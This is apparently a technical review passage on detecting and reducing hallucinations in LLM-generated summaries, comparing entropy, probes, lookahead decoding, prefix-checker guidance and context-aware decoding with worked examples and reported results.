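The recurrent network improved on the linear classifier mostly by judging individual tokens better. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding up the evidence with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. The network's memory cut it by a further 1.9, which is within the margin of error.

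The network also extracts only about 0.78 nats of evidence per token, compared with the estimated 3.5 available. At that rate the formula predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half of the actual delay. Rescaling the network's output couldn't help, because the threshold would scale with it. Itkin also added measurements of how consistently the generator repeated a claim when it answered again, but this didn't shorten the delay.

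### Uncertainty is highest at the start of an error

One reason to expect a quick alarm is that generators are often uncertain just before they make a mistake. The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i P(i)\log P(i)$$

Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and is highest if every token is equally likely. In the Halden example, the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after "Four passengers were" give an entropy of 1.03 nats. If the generator then writes "killed", the summary is wrong, but the entropy falls to 0.33 nats because the next probabilities are 0.9 for "when" and 0.1 for "near".

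In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) found the same pattern in RAGTruth responses from four open models. They measured how well entropy separated unsupported tokens from supported ones, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of an unsupported span but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. The result for first tokens also varied widely between responses.

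Chakrabarti's study of factual answers similarly found that the generator's entropy rose sharply at the start of an unsupported claim but fell by half within a single token. The disagreement between the generator and a stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. A monitor that relies on entropy therefore has one good chance to detect an error, at the start of the claim, and if it misses it, waiting for more text won't help much.

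Another limitation of entropy is that it can identify a risky position but not a wrong word, because it depends on the generator's probabilities before a word is chosen. In the Halden example, entropy is 1.03 whether the generator then writes "injured" or "killed".

Text checkers, by contrast, compare the words with the source, so they can distinguish "injured" from "killed". They generally do better as the prefix grows, as MiniTruePrefixes' low F1 on short prefixes showed. Entropy could indicate where to look closely, and a text checker could then compare the candidate words. Itkin's detectors had both kinds of information and were still slow, so combining them doesn't guarantee a fast alarm.

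### Detectors that read the generator's internal states

Another approach is to use the generator's internal state to detect errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that take this state at each token and estimate the probability that the token belongs to a made-up name, date or citation. A simple probe adds almost no computation, because the generator computes these states anyway. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for entropy, and found 72% of the false items while flagging 10% of the true ones.

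These probes are trained to detect whether a claim is true, not whether a source supports it. Their training labels came from a Claude model that searched the web for each name or date. In the earlier example about Mr Juncker, such a probe should accept "Jean-Claude", which is correct but not in the article. It would also have no general knowledge with which to check how many passengers were hurt at Halden. Obeso and colleagues say their method doesn't explicitly target contradictions of a source, and they cite earlier probes that do, trained on tasks such as summarization.

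Their scores are also a poor measure of delay. A false name counts as detected if any of its tokens scores high enough, so an alarm on the last token counts as much as one on the first. The training method encourages this with good reason, since the error in "born in 2002" may be only in the final digits.

Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the generator as soon as a token's score passed a threshold, and having it answer "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of short factual questions and answered under 30% of those correctly. The probe raised accuracy on attempted questions, but when it reduced false answers meaningfully, about half of the correct answers were lost too.

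A generator's internal states can also be compared with a source. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the supplied documents influence each token, on the theory that supported tokens depend on them more. It also tracks indirect influence, because a supported token may depend on the documents only through words already in the answer. This avoids some false alarms on words that continue a supported phrase. However, the documents can influence a token without supporting it. "Killed" might score well because the Halden report contains the word, even though it appears there in "none was killed".

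*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a detector that is a separate language model. It reads a question and a finished answer, with no source document, and scores every token for errors of fact or logic. Min and colleagues trained it on mathematical solutions in which four other models had marked the mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, the smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an F1 of 63.6, compared with 55.1 for QwQ-32B, a far larger reasoning model.

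Checking whether a solution is correct is a different task from checking a summary against a news report, and skill at checking mathematical solutions didn't fully transfer even to computer code. The largest version's F1 fell from 64.6 on mathematics to 49.4 and 41.3 on two sets of programming problems. Adding code to the training data raised the programming scores to 73.6 and 70.2.

Min and colleagues designed the detector for finished answers, where a few false flags do little harm. On correct mathematical solutions, the largest version wrongly flagged about 1.3% of tokens. If each token independently had that chance of being flagged, and any flag stopped the generator, about 79% of correct 120-token solutions would never be finished.

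## Completing the summary provisionally and scoring that

Before anyone trained a checker for prefixes, researchers used lookahead. For each word it might write next, the generator provisionally finishes the summary and scores the completed text. *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) used lookahead for tasks such as writing a sentence that has to contain certain words. If one of those words is "snow", "winter" can be a better next word than the more probable "summer", because "snow" is more likely to follow "winter". Wan and colleagues adapted the method to summaries by replacing the required words with a faithfulness score.

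### The scoring rule

Let $y$ be the prefix including the candidate word, $z$ the provisional ending and $x$ the source. The candidate's score is

$$\text{score}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + c \cdot h(x, yz)$$

where $h$ is the faithfulness score of the completed summary and $c$ is a weight. (If the generator writes several endings for one candidate, the best score counts.) For $h$, Wan and colleagues used BS-Fact, which finds the most similar source token for each summary token and averages the similarities. To save time, they tried only the five most probable next tokens at each step.

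They chose the weight by testing values from 5 to 55 on development data, and settled on 25 for CNN/DM (the CNN and Daily Mail articles) and 55 for XSum. Since 55 was the highest value they tried, a higher one might have worked better on XSum. The weights are large because BS-Fact scores differ very little. On XSum, the average was 0.893 for greedy summaries and 0.908 for beam search with lookahead. With a weight of 55, raising a prefix's score by 0.01 has the same effect as making the prefix 1.7 times as probable.

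In the earlier beam search example, "killed when" ranked first because the generator gave it the highest probability. The table shows the three most probable candidates again, with invented faithfulness scores and a weight of 55:

| Prefix: "Four passengers were …" | Probability | Log-probability | Provisional ending | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| killed when | 0.27 | −1.31 | two trains collided | 0.93 | 49.84 |
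| injured and | 0.20 | −1.61 | none was killed | 0.96 | 51.19 |
| injured when | 0.175 | −1.74 | two trains collided | 0.95 | 50.51 |

The false candidate now ranks last of the three. If the two candidates outside this group also score below 50.51, beam search keeps "injured and" and "injured when", neither of which reports deaths. The program then discards the endings and repeats the procedure for the next word.

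### Whether the ending is needed

Wan and colleagues tested this by using the same method with greedy decoding but scoring only the prefix. They measured the results with DAE, a checker that examines the grammatical links between words and counts a sentence as wrong if it judges any link unsupported. The DAE error rates (lower is better) were:

| | XSum | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 65.35 | 8.15 |
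| Scoring the partial summary | 64.06 | 8.19 |
| Scoring the completed summary | 60.46 | 5.70 |

Scoring the partial summary achieved about a quarter of the improvement on XSum and none on CNN/DM. Choosing prefixes that scored well on BS-Fact, the score used for steering, evidently did little to raise even the BS-Fact scores of the finished summaries. On a scale of 0 to 100, their average rose from 89.28 to 89.39 on XSum and fell from 93.15 to 93.13 on CNN/DM.

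There is a theoretical reason to distrust such scores. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a model trained only to rank complete texts can give partial texts any score. For example, it could give every partial text a 0 and every complete text the right score, which would fit its training data perfectly but offer no guidance until the last token. BS-Fact isn't trained on rankings, so the proof doesn't strictly cover it, but any checker trained only on finished text may have a similar problem. A checker trained on prefixes might not, but the experiment didn't include one.

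Lookahead helped more when combined with beam search. The DAE error rate fell from 63.49 to 50.04 on XSum and from 3.30 to 1.68 on CNN/DM.

### Human ratings

Wan and colleagues also had people rate summaries of 200 articles from each dataset, with three ratings per summary and the majority deciding. For XSum, the results were:

| Method | No error | Minor error | Major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 45.0% | 12.0% | 43.0% |
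| Beam search | 43.5% | 12.0% | 44.5% |
| Beam search, then choosing the most faithful candidate | 49.5% | 14.0% | 36.5% |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 12.0% | 31.5% |

With 200 summaries per method, the 13-point gain over beam search has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so it is probably real. The 7-point lead over choosing among finished candidates could be due to chance. On CNN/DM there was almost nothing to improve, since 98.0% of beam search summaries already had no error. With lookahead, 98.5% had none.

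The summaries became more faithful without becoming less informative. Annotators who compared five summaries of each article most often chose the lookahead version as the most informative, although they agreed with one another only weakly. The lookahead summaries did copy somewhat more from the source. On the XSum articles, a measure of how far the wording departs from the source fell by 7% relative to beam search, while the share of error-free summaries rose by 30%.

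### Using an entailment model as the scorer

Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, scored the completed summaries with an NLI model. At each step, their method completes twice as many candidates as there are beams and takes a weighted average of each candidate's probability and the entailment probability of its completed summary. It adds this average to the beam's running total. In most of their experiments, the entailment probability had a weight of 0.8. (Their pseudocode has the weights the other way round, but their equation and examples fit this version.)

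The generator tended to finish summaries in similar words whatever the prefix contained, so the entailment scores were not very informative about the candidates. To address this, they made the generator attend more to the parts of the source related to the prefix, and waited until the prefix had a minimum number of words before scoring it.

One of their examples is an article about a tennis star's car accident that led to another person's death. All five beams of the ordinary search contained the claim that the player had died, and none did once the search included entailment scores.

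The overall results were mixed. On XSum, the score from the simpler version of SummaC improved from −0.358 to −0.279, but on CNN/DM it fell from 0.137 to 0.032. Four annotators rated the faithfulness of 50 summaries from 1 to 5, and this method averaged 3.48, compared with 3.37 for beam search. Sridhar and Visser report statistically significant gains over two other methods for reducing hallucination, but not over beam search. Their evidence for lookahead is therefore much weaker than that of Wan and colleagues.

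They also tried scoring less often to save time. The results on XSum were identical whether they scored every two, four or eight tokens, which they took as a sign that the beams stay on course between checks. But the SummaC score was −0.340 at all three intervals, close to the −0.358 of beam search without scoring. If the other settings were the same, most of the benefit disappeared when they stopped scoring at every token.

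### Errors that exist only in the ending

One objection from Harary and colleagues is that the only error may be in the provisional ending. Suppose a summary of the Halden report could begin with "Two trains" or "A signal". The generator completes the first as "Two trains collided near Halden on Tuesday" and the second as "A signal had failed, the operator said". The wrong day lowers the first completion's score, so lookahead may choose "A signal". But "Two trains" is not an error, and the generator could still write the correct day, "Monday", when it reaches that word.

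An error in the ending affects the choice only if the competing endings don't share it. If both completed summaries gave the wrong day, both scores would drop by a similar amount and the ranking would probably stay the same.

A defender of lookahead can reply that it helps to know about a likely error in advance. If the generator would wrongly write "Tuesday" nine times out of ten after "Two trains collided near Halden on", then "Two trains" is a risky way to begin. The probability that a randomly sampled ending is faithful equals the prefix value, so lookahead in effect estimates that value from a single sample.

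There is some evidence that endings carry this kind of information. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) had a language model judge whether a sentence was hallucinated, with or without seeing four sampled possibilities for the next sentence. The sampled sentences were more often hallucinated when the current one was. Including them improved average AUROC by 0.6 to 5.9 points across all nine combinations of model and detection method. But most of the test sentences were general factual claims with no source document, and the result is a correlation, so it supports the reply only indirectly.

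A single sample is also a crude estimate, and with greedy decoding, repeating it can't improve the estimate because the ending is the same every time. But when Wan and colleagues compared types of ending on XSum, using greedy decoding for the summary itself, greedy endings gave the lowest DAE error rate, at 60.46, against 61.90 for beam search endings and 62.35 for sampled ones. This may be because a greedy ending is closest to what a greedy generator will write. Wan and colleagues suggest that beam search endings didn't help because the generator may not be able to follow the path they explore.

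The reply is also weak because lookahead will run again at later steps. When the generator reaches "on", lookahead can steer it towards "Monday". The steered generator is more likely to finish faithfully than the provisional ending suggests, so lookahead scores a prefix too low when it could fix the prefix's problems later.

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue generally against scoring a prefix by the average of its possible endings. In their example, one prefix is equally likely to lead to a text that scores 6 or one that scores −6, while another always leads to a text that scores 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a method based on averages rejects the only prefix that can lead to the best text. They propose scoring each prefix by its best possible ending, because a score meant to improve a generator shouldn't depend on how likely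 that generator is to produce each ending.

If a faithful summary scores 1 and an unfaithful one scores 0, the best-ending score is essentially the test of support, and the average is the prefix value. Scoring by the best ending makes sense if later checks can reliably find that ending. If they often miss errors, the average is safer because it favors prefixes that need less correction.

### The cost of a summary for every candidate

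Harary and colleagues also object to the amount of computation required. Consider a 60-token summary with five candidates at each step. The first step needs five endings of 59 tokens, the second needs five of 58, and so on. If every completed summary is 60 tokens long, the generator writes 5 × 1,770 = 8,850 extra tokens to produce 60, and beam search multiplies this by the number of beams. Lookahead took Wan and colleagues 33 hours on XSum and about 70 on CNN/DM, compared with about four hours for ordinary beam search. When Harary and colleagues ran it on XSum with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, each summary took 114.1 seconds, compared with 1.74 without lookahead.

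A smaller model can write the endings. In *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2024), a small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. If the large model accepts enough of the draft and the accepted part also scores well on the task, those tokens become part of the text. The method was about 3 to 12 times faster than ordinary lookahead. In the fastest case, 87.9% of responses were harmless, compared with 91.8% for ordinary lookahead and 80.3% for greedy decoding. Nakshatri and colleagues tested only harmlessness and the use of required words, so the loss of faithfulness in summaries could be different.

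Another option is to use completions when training the scorer instead of when scoring. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a separate scorer, as Meng and colleagues did, to predict how well a generator's continuations of a given prefix will do on average. Once trained, the scorer needs no provisional endings.

Wan and colleagues chose distillation, which removes the checker from the writing process altogether. They used lookahead to write summaries of the training articles, then trained a new copy of the summarizer on both these and the original human-written ones. The new model, called the student, uses plain greedy decoding. On XSum, the results were:

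| | Seconds per summary | DAE error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, greedy decoding | 0.39 | 65.35 |
| Lookahead (the teacher) | 3.00 | 52.50 |
| Student, greedy decoding | 0.49 | 58.02 |

The student took about a sixth of the teacher's time and kept 57% of its improvement in the DAE error rate. Producing the training summaries took ten hours on eight GPUs, and training the student took about five more. Each new generator would require repeating this work. The student also has no checker when it writes, so it can't detect an error in a particular summary.

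Further rounds of distillation can recover the lost faithfulness, but they reduce the summaries' overlap with the human-written ones. Wan and colleagues repeated the process five times, using a teacher that needed less computation and chose the most faithful of several finished summaries. The DAE error rate fell to 45.85, below that of lookahead. Over the five rounds, ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap, fell from 36.59 to 33.60. Some of that drop may be harmless, because a more faithful model should leave out the unsupported facts in the human-written XSum summaries.

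## Lowering the probability of unsupported next words

Harary and colleagues dispense with the provisional ending. Their method has MiniTruePrefixes score the prefix that each candidate word would create, then lowers the logits of candidates that score badly before the generator chooses. At each step:

1. Keep the generator's top-p candidates, with *p* at 0.9, and discard every other token.
2. Append each candidate to the prefix and have the checker score the result.
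3. If the score $s$ is below 0.5, add $\lambda \log\frac{s}{1-s}$ to the candidate's logit, with $\lambda = 5$. Otherwise leave the logit alone.
4. Keep the three partial summaries with the highest total of adjusted log-probabilities, as in ordinary beam search.

The added term is 0 at a score of 0.5 and becomes more negative as the score falls below that. Suppose the checker in the Halden example gives "injured", "killed" and "left" scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.45. All three words are candidates because "injured" and "killed" have a combined probability of only 0.8.

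| Next word | Original probability | Checker's score | Added to logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| injured | 0.5 | 0.95 | nothing | 0.87 |
| killed | 0.3 | 0.10 | −10.99 | 0.00 |
| left | 0.2 | 0.45 | −1.00 | 0.13 |

Adding a number to one logit multiplies that word's odds (its probability divided by the combined probability of the alternatives) by *e* to the power of that number. The penalty therefore multiplies the odds by $\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^5$:

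| Checker's score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds multiplied by | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

A score of 0.10 nearly rules a word out, while 0.45 lowers its probability only mildly, so small mistakes by the checker do little harm. For example, the checker wrongly gives the supported prefix "Four passengers were left" a score of 0.45, but "left" keeps about two-thirds of its probability. A confident mistake does much more harm. If the checker gave "injured" a score of 0.10 as well, "left" would end up with a probability of over 99.9%.

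With three beams and only three possible words, the search keeps all three prefixes after the first step, even "killed". At the next step, "injured and", "injured when" and "injured near" fill the beams, with probabilities of about 0.35, 0.31 and 0.22. No continuation of "left" can exceed 0.13, and "killed when", which ranked first in the ordinary beam search, is now below 0.00001.

Flagging an error one word late may be much less useful, depending on whether the program rescales the next-word probabilities to sum to one after applying the penalty, which Harary and colleagues don't specify. Suppose the checker passes "killed" but gives both "killed when" and "killed near" a score of 0.10, so that both continuations receive the same penalty. If the program rescales the probabilities after "killed", the penalty cancels out, and the false beam loses no probability relative to the other beams.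 If it doesn't rescale them, both continuations keep the penalty, and beam search will drop them as long as another beam is free of the error.

### Why the threshold is 0.5

Harary and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by trying odd values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 15 on 500 CNN/DM articles. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 on 500 articles from each dataset. The faithfulness score is the average percentage of a summary's sentences that a version of MiniCheck judges supported:

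| Threshold | CNN/DM faithfulness | XSum faithfulness | CNN/DM ROUGE-L | XSum ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.2 | 72.8 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| 0.3 | 79.4 | 74.6 | 16.9 | 13.6 |
| 0.5 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 16.9 | 13.6 |
| 0.6 | 77.1 | 74.5 | 16.8 | 13.7 |
| 0.7 | 69.9 | 60.2 | 15.8 | 13.0 |
| 0.8 | 64.5 | 58.0 | 15.5 | 12.7 |
| 0.9 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| 1.0 | 87.9 | 79.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 |

Faithfulness rises as the threshold increases to 0.5, drops sharply between 0.6 and 0.9, and is highest at 1.0. Harary and colleagues say that boosting well-supported words interfered with the generator's ability to write good text. That explains the lower ROUGE-L at high thresholds, but not the drop in faithfulness, because the drop disappears when the boosting is greatest.

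The formula may explain why, though Harary and colleagues don't draw this inference. The term $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$ is positive for scores above 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.8, the rule multiplies the odds of a word that scores 0.75 by 3⁵, or 243. It doesn't adjust a word that scores 0.95, because that score is above the threshold. The rule thus promotes moderately supported words over well-supported ones. If "left" scored 0.75 in the Halden example, its probability would rise from 0.2 to 0.99, at the expense of "injured".

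The other rows fit this explanation. At a threshold of 0.6, the boost is at most 1.5⁵, or about 8, and the drop is small. At 1.0, no word is exempt, so better-supported words always get larger boosts and faithfulness recovers. But the checker's scores then far outweigh the generator's probabilities. A word that scores 0.99 gets a boost about 3,800 times as large as one that scores 0.95, though the difference between those scores is probably weak evidence of which word is better.

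If this is right, the experiment doesn't show that a stricter threshold is harmful. A fairer test would subtract the log-odds of the threshold, so that the adjustment is zero at the threshold and negative below it.

### Results

Harary and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 articles from each dataset, with generators from two families, Llama and OLMo. For the faithfulness scores they used a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters:

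| Generator | XSum, unguided | XSum, guided | CNN/DM, unguided | CNN/DM, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 66.7 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3B | 76.2 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| Llama 8B | 81.5 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| OLMo 1B | 68.3 | 76.1 | 72.2 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 85.2 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 90.3 |

The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.6 points, so any of the gains is unlikely to be due to chance. Better generators gain fewer points, but they also have fewer errors to remove. For the Llama models, the share of unsupported sentences falls by 24% to 30%, whatever their size. For OLMo 7B, it falls by only 16% on XSum and 20% on CNN/DM, possibly because Harary and colleagues limited the checker to seven candidates per beam, compared with 20 for the Llama models.

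The OLMo results also show that the checker works with a generator whose tokenizer differs from the checker's. MiniTruePrefixes is a Llama model, so it shares a vocabulary with the Llama generators but not with OLMo.

GPT-4.1 rated summaries of 1,000 articles per dataset for consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings improved less for the stronger models. On XSum, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.13 for Llama 1B and from 3.63 to 3.84 for Llama 8B. On CNN/DM, the average for Llama 8B went from 3.87 to 3.90, which is within the margin of error.

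The method had little effect on other measures of quality. ROUGE-L rose by 0.9 points for Llama 1B on CNN/DM and fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points for the Llama models on XSum, where many human-written summaries contain unsupported facts. MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text, changed by less than 2 points.

Some of the gain may come from beam search. Harary and colleagues report results for three beams but describe the unguided baseline only as standard generation. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) compared decoding methods using AlignScore, another automatic measure of faithfulness. On XSum, a Llama model scored 86.1 with beam search, 83.6 with greedy decoding and about 67 with random sampling. If the unguided models didn't use beams, the tables above overstate the checker's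 contribution.

One of Harary and colleagues' own examples shows that errors remain with their method. The source is a news item about the footballer Pidgeley, who "had been playing" for Leatherhead, has made 260 appearances for nine clubs, and could soon make his debut for Forest Green Rovers. The unguided summary says he currently plays for Forest Green, which Harary and colleagues count as a hallucination. The guided summary calls him a "Leatherhead player" who has made "over 260 league appearances". The words "over" and "league" aren't in the source, which implies that he has left Leatherhead.

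### Can a guided 3B model replace an 8B one?

In their abstract, Harary and colleagues say that the guided 3B model matches the faithfulness and running time of the 8B model with half the memory. The generator and checker together have about 4 billion parameters, so the claim about memory is reasonable. The rest holds on XSum but not fully on CNN/DM:

| | XSum: guided 3B | XSum: plain 8B | CNN/DM: guided 3B | CNN/DM: plain 8B |
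|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (MiniCheck) | 82.4 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 87.9 |
| Consistency (GPT-4.1) | 3.59 | 3.63 | 3.73 | 3.87 |
| Seconds per summary | 5.43 | 5.30 | 7.18 | 6.76 |

On XSum, the differences in faithfulness and consistency are both small enough to be due to chance. On CNN/DM, the guided 3B model is 2.1 points less faithful, about three times the standard error of the difference, and GPT-4.1 also rates it lower. It still closes about three-quarters of the gap between the plain 3B and 8B models, so it may be a good choice on a device that can't hold the 8B model.

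### Guiding with a checker trained on whole text

To find out whether training on prefixes matters for steering, Harary and colleagues replaced MiniTruePrefixes with MiniTrue, the version trained only on complete text. Faithfulness on XSum was as follows:

| Generator | Unguided | Guided by MiniTrue | Guided by MiniTruePrefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 66.7 | 72.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3B | 76.2 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
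| Llama 8B | 81.5 | 79.7 | 87.0 |

MiniTrue helped the two smaller generators but made the 8B model worse. False alarms are a likely cause, since MiniTrue raised about twice as many as MiniTruePrefixes on RAGTruthPrefixes. A weak generator makes enough errors that such a checker still helps overall, but a stronger one more often has the right word, so a larger share of the penalties fall on good words.

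However, the score GPT-4.1 gave the 8B model rose from 3.63 without guidance to 3.75 with MiniTrue and 3.84 with MiniTruePrefixes. MiniTruePrefixes is the better guide by both measures, but they differ on whether MiniTrue is worse than no guidance.

### Comparison with lookahead

Harary and colleagues also ran lookahead with Llama 1B, using MiniTrue to score the provisionally completed summaries. Faithfulness was 70.9 on XSum and 75.9 on CNN/DM, about midway between the scores for the unguided model and prefix guidance. Lookahead took about 24 times as long as prefix guidance on XSum and 28 times as long on CNN/DM.

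On XSum, lookahead also did slightly worse than applying MiniTrue directly to prefixes, which scored 72.4. Wan and colleagues had instead found that scoring the completed summary helped considerably more than scoring the prefix. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question. Wan and colleagues used older generators and a similarity measure as the scorer. In the newer experiment, lookahead and prefix guidance differ both in whether they use a provisional ending and in how they combine the checker's score with the generator's probabilities.

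### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding needs no checker. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed running the generator twice at each step, with and without the source, and favoring words that the source makes more probable:

$$\text{new probability} \propto P_{\text{with}} \times \left(\frac{P_{\text{with}}}{P_{\text{without}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Context-aware decoding, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5 for summaries, is meant to reduce the influence of what the generator remembers from training. In one example, an obituary of the actor Lally doesn't give his age. Ordinary decoding produced a summary saying he had died "aged 82", while context-aware decoding left the age out.

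Like CORTEX, the method measures how much the source influences a word, not whether the source supports it. Two invented cases continue the prefix "Four passengers were". In case A, the generator associates train collisions with deaths, so "killed" is probable until the generator reads the source. In case B, reading the source makes "killed" more probable because the report contains the word.

| Next word | With source | Case A: without source | Case A: result | Case B: without source | Case B: result |
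|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| injured | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| killed | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| left | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The method lowers the probability of the false word in case A and raises it in case B.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models, and all of them improved on both datasets. On XSum, LLaMA-30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual accuracy, rose from 47.7 to 66.4. FLAN-T5 11B, a model trained to follow instructions, gained less, rising from 29.8 to 35.0.

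Harary and colleagues applied context-aware decoding to Llama 1B and measured MiniCheck faithfulness of 70.1 on XSum and 75.5 on CNN/DM, compared with 74.8 and 79.2 for prefix guidance. But they sampled words at random for context-aware decoding, following its original setup, and used beam search for prefix guidance. Beam search alone can improve faithfulness substantially, so the comparison may be unfair to context-aware decoding.

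The running times are also hard to interpret. Context-aware decoding took 13.3 seconds per summary on XSum, compared with 4.84 for prefix guidance and 1.74 for the unguided model. Context-aware decoding runs the generator twice, so it should take about twice as long as the unguided model, not nearly eight times as long. The extra time is probably due more to the software than to the method.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found that context-aware decoding can make correct answers wrong. They tested six models on questions about a supplied passage. The method raised scores by 7.8 points when the passage contradicted what the model had memorized, but lowered them by 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it caused the model to miss 7.1% of the questions it otherwise got right.

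Their alternative separates two influences on the model. It compares the full prompt with one that tells the model to ignore the passage and with one that contains a different passage, and it weights each comparison separately. This gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but made 3.7% of correct answers wrong. Lee and colleagues didn't test the method on summaries, where the balance of gains and losses could be different.

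Another approach raises the logits of words that appear in the source. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, tried a fixed boost and two versions that adapt to the example. With Llama 3 8B on XSum, a version that scales the boost by the source's overall influence scored 66.85 on FactKB, compared with 45.77 for context-aware decoding. But the Halden report contains the word "killed", so a fixed boost would raise the logit of "killed" as much as that of "injured". Of these methods, only prefix guidance directly checks whether the source supports the summary's claims.

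### What the guidance costs

Because computation per token grows roughly in line with model size, we can estimate the cost from the parameter counts. If the generator has $N_g$ parameters, the checker has $N_c$, and the checker scores $M$ candidates per step, guidance multiplies the total computation by

$$1 + M\,\frac{N_c}{N_g}$$

Harary and colleagues found that the checker scored about six candidates per step on average. With a 1B generator, the same size as the checker, that gives a factor of 7. The same formula gives about 3.5 for a 3B generator and 1.9 for an 8B one.

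The measured increase in running time was smaller. Guidance made Llama 1B 2.8 to 2.9 times slower, Llama 3B 1.6 to 1.8 times slower and Llama 8B 1.4 times slower. This is probably mainly because the checker processes all the candidates together. A graphics processor that generates one summary at a time has spare capacity, so scoring six words takes little longer than scoring one. A server that writes many summaries at once has less spare capacity, so the increase there could be closer to the theoretical figure.

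More basically, the method has to change the generator's logits at every step, which commercial interfaces often don't allow. Harary and colleagues therefore limit it to models whose logits are accessible. Context-aware decoding has the same problem. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, couldn't test their version on GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 because those models' interfaces don't expose token-level logits.

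### Checking only some of the tokens

Harary and colleagues suggest running the checker only at punctuation marks or when the generator is uncertain, but they didn't test either. Running it at one step in five would cut the theoretical factor for a 1B generator from 7 to 2.2.

Checking at punctuation doesn't fit the penalty rule well. When the generator reaches the comma in "Four passengers were killed, the operator said", it has already written the false word, and lowering the comma's probability won't remove it. The check could still help choose among beams if one of them avoided the error.

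It does have the advantage of giving the checker complete phrases to judge. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) uses a similar approach to steer a generator with a reward model, which scores text quality. It divides the text into segments at points where the generator is uncertain, then accepts or rejects each segment as a whole. The reward models remained accurate on segments that were complete in meaning.

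Uncertainty suits the penalty rule better because it can be measured before the generator chooses a word. In the Halden example, entropy is 1.03 nats after "Four passengers were" and 0.33 after "killed". With a threshold between the two, the checker would run for the important word after "were" and skip the word after "killed".

Running the checker only when entropy is high misses errors to which the generator assigns a high probability. If it wrongly gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.95 after "collided near Halden on", entropy is low and the checker doesn't run. But checking every token wouldn't correct this error either, because with top-p at 0.9 "Tuesday" is the only candidate, and "Monday" isn't available however low "Tuesday" scores. Many of the errors that an uncertainty rule misses are therefore ones that the full method can't fix at that word. The more serious losses would come from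 errors with moderately high probability, where a better candidate is available but entropy is below the threshold.

No published study appears to have tested either proposal with a prefix checker for summaries. The closest 2026 test is by Tao and Agrawal, who made context-aware decoding selective. At each token, their method compares the generator's predictions with and without the source:

- If they are similar and the prediction without the source is confident, it uses that one.
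- Otherwise, if the prediction with the source has a clear favorite, it uses that one.
- If neither applies, it contrasts the two, much as context-aware decoding does.

In question answering, the contrast was needed for only 1% to 2% of tokens. The selective method was more accurate overall than the versions that apply the contrast at every token, and had the highest AlignScore among the methods compared on a set of dialogue summaries. These results suggest that most tokens are better left uncorrected.

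It doesn't show that correcting a few tokens is enough to remove unsupported statements. When Tao and Agrawal dropped the contrast, accuracy changed by at most one point on four sets of 100 questions, so the occasional corrections contributed very little. The method also saves almost no time, because it runs the generator both with and without the source at every token to decide which prediction to use. A checker triggered by entropy would avoid that problem, since the generator's probabilities are already available.

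Researchers have used that kind of trigger in models that describe images. *See Only When Needed* (2026) strengthens the model's attention to the image only when entropy exceeds a threshold, to avoid damaging predictions that already fit the image. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to apply a fixed correction. Both methods correct the model's internal states, so their results don't show how often a separate text checker would need to run.

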